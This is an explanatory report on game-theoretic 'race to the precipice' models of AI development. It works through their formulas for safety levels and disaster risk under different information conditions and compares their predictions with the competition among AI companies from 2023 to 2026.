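# Race-to-the-precipice models of AI development, tested against the AI race of 2023–2026

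## What is a race to the precipice, and which race is it compared with?

A race to the precipice is a competition in which several teams try to be first to build a powerful technology and skimp on safety to gain speed, although an accident by the winner would harm them all. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman named the idea in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), an eight-page report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. They described teams racing to build the first true artificial intelligence (AI) and worked out what would make such a race more dangerous. More teams would usually increase the danger, and so would more hostility between them. They were surprised to find that better information about who is ahead would also increase it.

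Suppose three cooks are setting up stalls in the same wooden market hall, and whoever opens first will get the regular customers. Checking the gas pipes properly takes a week, and a fire at any stall would burn down the whole hall. A cook who waits for the check loses the regulars and is still at risk from the others' pipes. Each cook therefore has a reason to skip the check, even if all three would prefer that nobody skipped it.

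The lost week illustrates the safety-performance trade-off, the assumption that time or money spent on safety slows a team down. The fire is what economists call an external cost, because much of the damage from one cook's haste falls on other people, who had no say in it.

### A race between two teams

In a simple version of the race, two equally able AI teams each choose to be careful or hasty. A careful team causes no disaster if it wins, but a hasty one has a 20% chance of causing one. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is hasty, it wins. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. The scale comes from the 2013 model, but the particular numbers are only illustrative.

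| | Team B is careful | Team B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A is careful** | A gets 0.75, B gets 0.75 | A gets 0.40, B gets 0.80 |
| **Team A is hasty** | A gets 0.80, B gets 0.40 | A gets 0.60, B gets 0.60 |

If both teams are careful, each has an even chance of winning and gets 1 for a win and 0.5 for a loss, an average of 0.75. If only one team is hasty, it is certain to win unless there is a disaster, which it avoids 80% of the time. It therefore averages 0.80, and its careful rival averages 80% of 0.5, or 0.40.

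Haste raises A's payoff from 0.75 to 0.80 if B is careful, and from 0.40 to 0.60 if B is hasty. The payoffs are the same for B, so both choose haste and get 0.60 each, with a one-in-five chance of disaster. If both had been careful, each would have had 0.75 with no chance of disaster. The hasty outcome is still a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

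The result depends on the numbers. If the risk from haste rises to 30%, a team that is hasty alone gets only 0.70, less than the 0.75 it gets when both teams are careful. Mutual care is then an equilibrium too, but mutual haste remains one because a team that switched to care on its own would drop from 0.525 to 0.35. Which equilibrium the teams reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

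An ordinary patent race creates the same incentive for haste, but without the risk of a shared disaster. Suppose an accident ruined only the winner's project, and the loser kept its 0.5 regardless. Teams would still gain from haste, but a careful team that lost to a hasty one would get 0.50 instead of 0.40. The difference of 0.10 is the externality, the loss that a hasty winner imposes on a careful team when the disaster is shared. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make the same distinction between their model of AI competition and older economic models of research races, in which research does not expose all the competitors to a common disaster.

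### From patent races to AI

That older economics predates the 2013 report by more than thirty years. In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Loury (1979) modelled several identical firms that each decide only how much to invest. Each firm finishes at a random date, which tends to come sooner the more it invests, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. With more rivals, each firm invests less, yet the first success arrives sooner. If each of n firms succeeds at a rate h per year, the first success takes 1/(nh) years on average. For example, two firms at a rate of 0.2 need two and a half years, while five firms at the lower rate of 0.15 need about one year and four months. Loury also found that the firms spend more than would be best for them jointly, because they duplicate one another's efforts, and that too many firms enter.

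Lee and Wilde changed the model slightly in 1980 and found the opposite effect on individual effort, with each firm investing more as the number of rivals grows. Pollock (2008) surveys this literature in *The Economics of Knowledge* and finds that the answers to many questions depend on the model. The finding that a winner-takes-all race can produce too much research as well as too little held up fairly well.

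Other economists studied how the gap between competitors affects their effort. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added technological uncertainty and found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Pollock describes a 1983 model by Fudenberg and others in which firms that cannot immediately see a rival's effort do more research, whether they are ahead or behind, and the follower may jump into the lead. There is little field evidence on these models. One study of computer disk drives, cited by Pollock, found that firms behind the leader seemed to innovate more, which fits poorly with the idea that the leader always tries hardest.

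Economists had already asked how a race is affected by the number of rivals, the gap between them and what they know about one another, and had found that changing the assumptions could easily reverse the answer. Armstrong and colleagues, who came to the subject from arms control, cite none of this work.

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, compared the control of advanced AI with the history of nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that an "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical period in which AI systems design their own successors and progress becomes extremely fast, could turn a lead of a few months into a lead of many technological generations, and so into military dominance. The winner would get the gains from being first, while everyone would bear the risk of an accident. They announced a simple game-theoretic model in which the risk depends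 on the number of competitors, the randomness in development times, the rate at which a team can trade safety for speed, and how strongly each competitor wants to be the one that builds safe AI first. The competitors they considered were mainly states. A reader who had IBM in mind commented under the summary that a corporate race might deserve thought too.

The model in the 2013 report is close to that plan. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level. More safety makes a team less likely to win, and the winner's safety level determines how likely a disaster is. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is the version published three years later in *AI and Society*. Its abstract adds a condition, saying that the findings point toward safer development if they persist in more realistic models.

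By then the idea had reached many more readers through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which uses the race to argue for collaboration between AI projects. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, lists the benefits Bostrom expected, including more safety, slower progress and less damage from conflict. It also includes a dissent by the researcher Miles Brundage, who doubted that safety and capability have to conflict. He suggested that customers might reward careful companies, and that AI that works closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and was mostly useful for examining assumptions. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom warned that publishing source code and scientific results could make the competition so close that no team could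 win if it used any safety method that slowed it down or reduced performance.

### The contestants since ChatGPT

This report compares the model with the real AI race that began publicly in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Google and Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, released rival chatbots in the spring of 2023, and Elon Musk's xAI followed that November.

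Another group of companies entered the race by letting anyone download their models. Meta's Llama 2 came out in 2023 and was well behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives Llama 2 a score of 39.9 on a composite of four tests, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The French company Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023. A year later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model within about a point and a half of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same kind of composite. More Chinese models followed, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which the investor Tunguz dates to the same week of July 2026. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

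Which company leads the AI race has depended on the month and the test. *The World's Best AI Models Have a New King* (Elmarhar, 2026) reports that Anthropic held the top five places on LMArena, a public leaderboard, in July 2026. In September, *AI Watch* (The CODEW, 2026) counted releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta within 72 hours. Anthropic released new versions again on 9 November, during what *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) calls a price war. In late November, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score. On the same day, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering.

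Parekh estimates that, at their current pace, Anthropic brings in $81 billion a year and OpenAI about $70 billion. He values Anthropic, by then listed on the stock market, at about $1.2 trillion and the privately held OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. Anthropic has committed to buy $895 billion of computing power, and OpenAI $750 billion. He calls this a two-horse race. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, uses the same phrase but is much gloomier about OpenAI, which he sees as caught in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last one). The number of serious contestants, one of the model's main inputs, is therefore open to argument. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, also compete with one another.

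### What a fair test needs

Some people in this race describe a situation much like the one in the model. In September 2026 Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow on their own, and were asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. The situation they describe is nearly the definition of a bad Nash equilibrium. They are interested parties, however, and in the same article the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to technology companies' long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

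A bigger difficulty is that the model describes a single race, while AI companies since 2022 have competed through repeated product releases with no final winner. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be so powerful that only finishing first counts, and that each team chooses its safety level once. They mention a gradual "ratchet", in which every team trims its precautions a little in response to the others, but only as a way teams might reach the equilibrium. In the actual race, a company that trails in July can lead in November and earn billions in between, so it loses far less by coming second in one round than a team does by losing the model's only race.

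Repetition also lets rivals watch and respond to one another, which can change the outcome. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The two main patterns in their model are racing and pacing, where pacing means that the firms deliberately slow down so that safety work can keep up. Of these two, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, only pacing is when the risk is high, and both are possible in between. Cutting testing before a product launch is therefore good evidence that a company is under competitive pressure. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do with everything at stake, and so is restraint over a product launch.

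The releases may be early stages of the final race. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", and Axios described AI as beginning to accelerate its own development. If Shulman and Armstrong were right about how quickly a small lead could grow once AI speeds up its own development, each round will matter more than the last, and behaviour from 2023 may be a poor guide to behaviour at the end.

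Nobody outside a company directly observes its safety level. In the model, this level is a single number that represents both how much precaution a team takes and the probability that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Outsiders have to rely on indirect measures, such as how long testing lasted, how many people and computers worked on safety, which promises the company kept, and what went wrong after release. Any of these can change for other reasons. For example, testing may get shorter because the company has automated it. The absence of a catastrophe is also limited evidence of safety. If each of ten releases carried an independent 5% chance of disaster, there would still be about a 60% chance that none of them caused one.

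Brundage's doubt also affects what counts as evidence, because a company has no competitive reason to drop a precaution that doesn't put it at a disadvantage in the race. A cut in safety supports the model only if there is some sign that rivals caused it, such as a launch date moved to beat a competitor or an internal document that gives competition as the reason. Comparisons over time are harder still, because the model's claims assume that other things are equal, for example when comparing five teams with two that have the same skills and hostility. Between 2022 and 2026, the number of companies, their abilities, their money and their knowledge of one another all changed together.

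## How does the original model work?

Armstrong and colleagues reduce the race to three numbers: how many teams there are, how much they mind losing to one another, and how much difference skill makes. They then calculate how careful each team will be and how likely the winner is to cause a disaster, under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. A user of the model can change the number of teams or their hostility while keeping everything else the same, which isn't possible in the real race.

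### The rules

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, its ability to build AI before it takes any precautions. This is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

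Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6, and its rival has a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.3. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.4. The less able team wins because it was less careful, and there is a 70% chance of disaster.

As in the two-team race of the previous section, a team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity (0.5 in that race). A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who builds the AI, and a team with an enmity of 1 minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1 for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's win, but they leave that case out.

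The importance of capability, µ, is the difference in score between the weakest and strongest possible teams when both take the same precautions. Complete precautions always lower a team's score by one point. If µ is 4, that is a quarter of the difference, and a strong team can often take complete precautions and still win. If µ is 0.5, the strongest possible team with complete precautions scores less than the weakest possible team with none. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets µ as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

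Precautions lower a team's score, but a team that wins with a safety level of 0 is certain to cause a disaster and gets nothing. Each team therefore weighs its chance of winning against what the win would be worth. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28* addresses this point because Bostrom's book makes precautions sound like a pure disadvantage, in which case no team would have a reason to take them.

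### When no team knows any capabilities

In the no-information condition, teams know neither their rivals' capabilities nor their own. Armstrong and colleagues admit that this may seem strange, but they thought it was close to the state of AI research in 2013. Organisations knew how much money and talent they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Since every team is in the same position, there is an equilibrium in which all of them choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, so it now beats a rival that would have finished less than ε ahead. This changes the winner with probability ε/µ, regardless of the number of teams, because extra rivals make a close finish more likely but make it less likely that this team is one of the top two.

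Winning is worth s to the team, while losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the cut in safety brings an expected gain of ε × es/µ. It also has a cost, because the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI would now be more dangerous by ε. That costs ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

es/µ = 1/n, and so s = µ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams simply take complete precautions.

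With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, the safety level is 0.5. A team that lowers its level by 0.01 gains about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 from the better chance of winning and loses 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 from the greater danger, so it has no reason to change its level. If both teams were at complete safety, a team making the same cut would gain 0.01 and still lose only 0.005, so both would start cutting. If both were at 0.2, it would gain only 0.002 and lose 0.005, so both would do better to add precautions.

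### When each team knows only its own capability

With private information, a team can adjust its safety level to its own capability x. An equilibrium is now a rule, s(x), that is best for each team to follow if all the others follow it. Armstrong and colleagues assume that more capable teams end up with higher scores, because otherwise a team would gain by destroying some of its own capability. The most capable team therefore wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all n − 1 rivals are less capable.

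Again, let the team lower its safety by ε. Among its rivals, each extra unit of capability adds 1 − s′(x) to the score, where s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The cut therefore lets the team overtake rivals whose capability exceeds its own by up to ε/(1 − s′(x)). The probability that the strongest rival falls in that narrow band is

ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / [(1 − s′(x))µⁿ⁻¹].

Multiplying this by es(x), the advantage of winning over losing to a similar team, gives the expected gain. The cost is ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, the added danger times the chance that the team would have won anyway. Setting the two equal and cancelling leaves

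e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

A rule of the form s(x) = kx solves this equation if ek(n − 1) = 1 − k. That gives k = 1/(en − e + 1), and so

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. If µ = 1, a team with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives it a 60% chance of winning and an average payoff of 0.18. Lowering its safety level to 0.2 would raise its chance of winning to 80% but reduce its average payoff to 0.16. Raising its safety level to 0.4 would cut its chance of winning to 40% and also reduce its average payoff to 0.16.

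When enmity is 1, each team faces the same problem as a bidder in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays what it bid. Capability corresponds to the item's value to the bidder, the score to the bid, and safety to the profit left after paying. If there are two bidders, and their valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, each bids half its valuation. With more bidders, each bids closer to its full valuation, just as each team keeps less of its capability for safety when there are more teams.

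A team that learns its own capability is never more careful than it would have been without knowing it. The strongest possible team, with x = µ, chooses µ/(en − e + 1). Because enmity is at most 1, this is no more than µ/(en), the level every team chooses when it knows nothing about capabilities. Weaker teams choose less. A weak team knows it will probably lose, so cutting safety rarely hurts it, and the stronger teams then have less careful rivals to beat.

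### When everyone's capability is public

With public information, only the two most capable teams matter. Call the gap between them Δ. To overtake the leader, the follower has to set its own safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's level is s, the follower can therefore win with a safety level of just under s − Δ, which is also about what the win would be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader is safe from attack as long as the follower does not prefer to overtake, and the highest safety level it can afford is the one at which the follower is indifferent:

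s − Δ = (1 − e)s, and so s = Δ/e, with a maximum of 1.

For example, if the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower could win with a level just under 0.2, but it already gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by losing. If enmity is 1, losing is worth nothing to the follower, and the leader chooses a level of only 0.2. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take complete precautions.

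Armstrong and colleagues do not give the follower's safety level. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager derive it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) as (1 − e)Δ/e, which is 0.2 in the example with an enmity of 0.5. This level is low enough to stop the leader from adding more precautions.

The rules also allow more dangerous equilibria. A follower that is sure to lose is no worse off if it drops all its precautions. If it does, the leader has to lower its safety level to Δ to stay ahead, and neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. In the example, the leader's level could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. A version of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues gives a good reason to choose the top of that range. It adds some luck to the race, so the follower might win and has to care about its own safety level. This version has a single equilibrium, and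 the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e as the luck disappears.

### How likely is a disaster?

The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's average safety level. With no information, this is 1 − µ/(en). With private information, the most capable team wins, and the best of n teams has an average capability of nµ/(n + 1). With public information, the winner's safety depends on the capability gap between the top two teams, which averages µ/(n + 1). The complete formulas are a little longer because a team cannot be more than completely safe.

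| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

Putting numbers into the formulas gives the following risks.

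| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |

These figures are useful for comparing rows and columns, but they are not forecasts. Nobody knows the value of µ for real AI development, and the risk of 67% follows from choosing µ = 1 and an enmity of 1.

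Lowering enmity or raising µ reduces the risk wherever it is above zero. Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. This holds in general because private information never makes a team more careful than ignorance does, and the average safety level under public information is at most µ/[e(n + 1)], which is less than µ/(en).

### Is public information worse than private?

The two conditions are equal in the first two rows. At an enmity of 1, the average safety level is µ/(n + 1) in both as long as µ is no more than 1. Once µ passes 1, some leaders are further ahead than they need to be for complete safety. Their extra lead adds no safety, while other leaders with a rival close behind remain dangerous, so public information becomes the riskier condition.

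With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, however, public information is safer, with a risk of 42% against 56% with private information. When a follower can see it is behind and does not much mind losing, the leader can be more careful. This advantage disappears as capability becomes more important. At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give equal risks when µ is about 1.67, and private information is safer above that. At an enmity of 0.1, the risks are equal when µ is about 4.1.

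Armstrong and colleagues explain why private information eventually becomes safer than public information as µ rises. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take risks, so a dangerous winner requires every team to be weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/µⁿ for n teams. When capabilities are public, a dangerous winner requires only that the second team is close behind, which becomes less likely more slowly, as 1/µ. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, raising µ from 4 to 8 reduces the risk from 4.7% to 1.2% with private information, but only from 12% to about 6% with public information.

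The best-known finding is therefore weaker than its usual summary. According to the abstract of the 2013 report, danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, and Armstrong and colleagues kept that wording in the 2016 journal version. Their formulas support this claim when teams go from no information to either private or public information. When teams go from private to public information, whether danger increases depends on enmity and µ, as they acknowledge in the body of the report. Bova and colleagues also note that public information can be safer when enmity is low enough.

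### When do extra teams make the race safer?

Adding teams never lowers the risk in the no-information and public conditions, but it can when information is private. In the last two rows of the table, where enmity is 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the lower risk with five teams to the quality of the winner, since the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. This explanation is incomplete, because each team also becomes less careful when it has more rivals. A team needs a capability of at least 1.5 to take complete precautions when there are two teams, and at least 3 when there are five. As a result, the winner is more likely to be taking some risk when there are five teams (24% of the time, compared with 14%). But when a winner among five does take a risk, it is usually closer to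 complete safety, so the average chance of disaster is one in six instead of one in three.

Which effect is stronger depends on µ and on how many teams are already racing. With the same enmity and µ, the risk is about 3.1% for three or four teams, 4.0% for five and 6.4% for six. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if µ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already down to around 5%. At an enmity of 1, µ has to be above about 7.3. For these enmities, the exception therefore applies to races that are already fairly safe.

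Another exception occurs at very low enmity, and it applies to dangerous races too. As enmity approaches zero and teams hardly care who wins, the risk vanishes if they have no information or public information. With private information, two teams and µ = 1, it falls only to one third.

At an enmity of 0.05 and µ = 1, two teams have a risk of about 36% with private information and 5% with public information. The difference is so large because a team's precautions matter only if it wins. Suppose a weak team with almost no enmity decides to be much more careful. Its score falls, and it loses to even weaker teams that it would otherwise have beaten. Those teams are also less careful, so its extra caution would make the outcome worse. It would need public information to tell whether it is facing one of them or a strong, careful team to which it would happily lose.

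When enmity is this low, adding teams reduces the risk, because the winner is likely to be more capable and teams have little hostility to make them cut precautions. With private information, an enmity of 0.05 and µ = 1, the risk falls from about 36% for two teams to 31% for five. Armstrong and colleagues write that adding teams will certainly make things worse when µ is low, but this is false under their own formula when enmity is also this low.

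### Which assumptions carry the results?

In the model, the race happens once and each team chooses its safety level once. A reader objected to this in *AI arms race*, a 2017 online discussion in which Armstrong answered questions about the paper, arguing that a laboratory's leaders might invest much more in safety once they came to believe their current work was dangerous. The reader saw this as a reason to doubt that knowing one's own progress makes the race more dangerous. It is a good objection, since learning that AI is near could change a team's beliefs about the danger as well as about its chances of winning, and the model includes only the second effect. Dynamic models, in which teams can respond to one another over time, can also reverse the model's conclusion about secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a safe pace.

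The team with the top score is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because research involves luck and a team slightly behind may still make the discovery. The assumption matters most when capabilities are public and two teams are nearly level, because even a tiny cut in safety then decides the race. In a less decisive race, where a small lead only improves a team's chances, teams gain less from such a cut.

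In the model, each point of safety, from the first to the last, lowers a team's score by one point. This rules out Brundage's suggestion, described in the previous section, that safety might help a company compete. It also rules out precautions that make a team much safer but barely lower its score. Real developers may be able to remove much of the danger with little competitive loss, but lose far more by removing the rest. If so, a competitive team might keep the precautions that barely set it back and drop the others, and the race would be safer than the formulas suggest.

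A disaster is equally bad for every team, and worse than losing for any team whose enmity is below 1. Bova and colleagues point out that a disaster need not mean the end of humanity. An accident that led to a complete ban on the technology would also leave every team with nothing. The payoffs would be different if a disaster mostly hurt people outside the teams. The model does not count harm to the public separately.

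The teams are also more alike than real competitors. They have the same enmity toward one another, they draw their capabilities independently from the same range, and they all know n, e and µ. These assumptions poorly describe a race between a government and a start-up, or between two companies that share researchers and suppliers.

Very little in the model is specific to AI. In the 2017 discussion, a reader said it would suit bioengineering or a superweapon just as well. Armstrong conceded that it could fit many problems but suspected that it fitted AI more naturally than most. He argued that if neither side builds nuclear weapons, the result is much like that of a very close race, except that nobody has spent the money. AI, by contrast, would bring huge benefits unless it failed just as drastically. The model's simplicity has probably helped it last. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed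 of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic analysis, still cites it for the point that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

### What did the authors recommend?

Armstrong and colleagues' most direct advice is to encourage teams to merge. At µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, going from five teams to two cuts the no-information risk from 80% to 50%. Going down to one removes it, because a team without rivals has no reason to skimp on safety. A reader in the 2017 discussion concluded that one should hope for a monopoly rich enough to absorb most AI researchers. The model supports that conclusion, but it doesn't cover how a monopolist might use its power. Armstrong and colleagues thought splitting teams up would be useful only in very specific situations. It could help in the exceptional cases with private information, but only if the separated teams did not remember each other's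 capabilities.

They also recommend reducing enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, starting joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Teams that trust one another might also agree to be safer than they would be at equilibrium.

Bova and colleagues examine one way to lower enmity by contract, a windfall clause, in which developers commit to giving away a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. If the winner gives away part of the prize, rivals lose less by coming second, so they behave as if they minded losing less. For example, if two firms with an enmity of 0.5 pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well, and regard such a donation as only 20% as bad as a disaster, they behave as if their enmity were about 0.28. With µ = 2 and public information, the risk falls from 23% to 13%. If they pledge the whole prize, the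 risk falls to zero, and both firms still expect to come out ahead as long as they regard the donation as no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster. These results assume that the winner keeps its promise.

Armstrong and colleagues think little can be done about µ, which depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest directing research toward approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. They also suggest that teams share more information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep it private when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They add, though, that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, so following this advice could raise the enmity that their other advice is meant to reduce.

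### What does the model predict?

The results give several predictions to compare with the race since 2022, each of which assumes that other things stay equal:

- More teams make the race more dangerous if they know nothing about capabilities or know everyone's. If each team knows only its own, extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal or when there is almost no enmity.
- More enmity makes the race more dangerous. Removing it removes the danger too, except when capabilities are private.
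- The race becomes safer as skill matters more and skimping on safety gains less.
- Teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. Making private capabilities public adds to the danger when enmity is high and skill matters, but can reduce it when enmity is low or skill matters little.
- If capabilities are public, the leader takes the fewest precautions when its nearest rival is close behind, and more as its lead grows. If they are private, the teams that know they are weak take the greatest risks.

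## What did other models of the 2010s add, and do people play as they predict?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses a safety level once, after working out the best reply to its rivals. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues instead modelled a race of many rounds in which developers copy whoever is doing well. They found that the length of the race affects whether safety rules help or do harm.

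### A race in many rounds

In each round, a team plays safe or unsafe. Safe play costs money and moves the team forward at speed 1, while unsafe play is free and moves it at a higher speed, s (a speed here, not a safety level). A team needs W rounds to finish if it always plays safe and W/s if it never does. In every round, the teams also share a small income in proportion to their speed. The first to finish takes a large prize, and teams that finish together split it.

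A team that always plays unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. Playing unsafe half the time halves the risk. A regulator may also catch an unsafe team, which then earns nothing in that round.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers racing in pairs. Some developers always play safe, some never do, and conditional ones start safe and then copy their rival's last move. From time to time, a developer compares its earnings with another's and is more likely to adopt the other's strategy the more the other has earned. Occasionally, a developer tries a random strategy.

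### When the race is short

In a short race, the prize is so large that the income from each round hardly matters. Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two safe teams finish together and split the prize, earning, say, 1 unit each per round. Two unsafe teams also split the prize but finish sooner, so each earns 1.5 per round if it avoids a setback. An unsafe team that races a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 3 per round if it avoids a setback, while the safe team gets nothing.

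| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe team earns** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe team earns** | 3(1 − p) | 1.5(1 − p) |

Everyone does better with safety if 1 is more than 1.5(1 − p), which requires a setback risk p above 0.33. For any other speed s, the threshold is 1 − 1/s.

Safe play needs a much higher risk than that to spread. In a large population, the strategy more likely to take over is the one that earns more when half the teams are safe and half unsafe. With that split, a safe team earns 0.5 on average and an unsafe one earns 2.25(1 − p), so the safe team earns more only if the risk p is above 0.78. For other speeds s, the threshold is 1 − 1/(3s).

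The two thresholds create three zones. Below a risk of 0.33, in what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, unsafe play is better for the developers as a group, and it spreads. Between 0.33 and 0.78, in the dilemma zone, they would all earn more by playing safe, but unsafe play spreads anyway. Above 0.78, in the compliance zone, safe play is better and prevails. Han and colleagues argue that a short race needs safety rules only in the dilemma zone.

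Teams that imitate each other can abandon safety even when universal safety is a Nash equilibrium. At a risk of 0.7, a lone unsafe team earns 0.9 while the safe teams earn 1, so universal safety is an equilibrium. But if half the teams become unsafe, they earn 0.68 on average and the safe teams earn only 0.5, so imitation will probably lead the rest to abandon safety too.

With five teams in each race, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, while the lower one stays at 0.33. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and that team wins. This result agrees with the original model's main prediction about extra competitors.

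The claim that unsafe play can be collectively better refers to the developers' average earnings, which exclude harm to the public. Han and colleagues did try a version in which one team's disaster also ruins its rivals, but the short-race thresholds did not change, because a safe team that has lost to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose. In the original model's terms, these teams behave as if their enmity were 1.

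### Why a long race changes the answer

If the race takes a million rounds, the prize adds almost nothing to a team's earnings per round, so the result depends almost entirely on regular income. Han and colleagues set the total income at 4 per round and the cost of safety at 1. Two safe teams then earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe teams save that cost and earn 2 each, but they risk a setback. Without a regulator, unsafe play is therefore better for the developers as a group when that risk is below 0.5.

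A long race also gives conditional developers time to respond to an unsafe rival. They lose a little in the first round and then match the rival, whereas in a short race they could lose the prize because of that first round. Han and colleagues' formulas imply that conditional developers can compete with unsafe ones at any risk above 0.25, while developers who always play safe need a risk above 0.64.

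When the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers are more careful than is good for their earnings. At a risk of 0.4, for example, they settle on safe play and earn 1 each, although they would each earn 1.2 if all of them played unsafe. A regulator who enforced safety would keep their earnings at 1. Han and colleagues conclude that in this range it would be better to monitor less and encourage risk-taking.

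That conclusion depends on a questionable assumption. A conditional developer facing an unsafe rival plays unsafe in every round after the first, but the payoff table gives it no setback risk. If it bore the same risk as its rival, it could compete only if that risk were above 0.5, the same point at which safety becomes better for the group, so the zone of excessive caution would disappear. It also disappears in the version with shared disasters. The case for lighter regulation in a long race is therefore much weaker than the case for regulation in the middle of a short one.

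Catching unsafe teams and taking away their income also works better in a long race, where that income matters. In a short race, a team can lose a round's income and still win the prize, so this kind of penalty hardly deters it.

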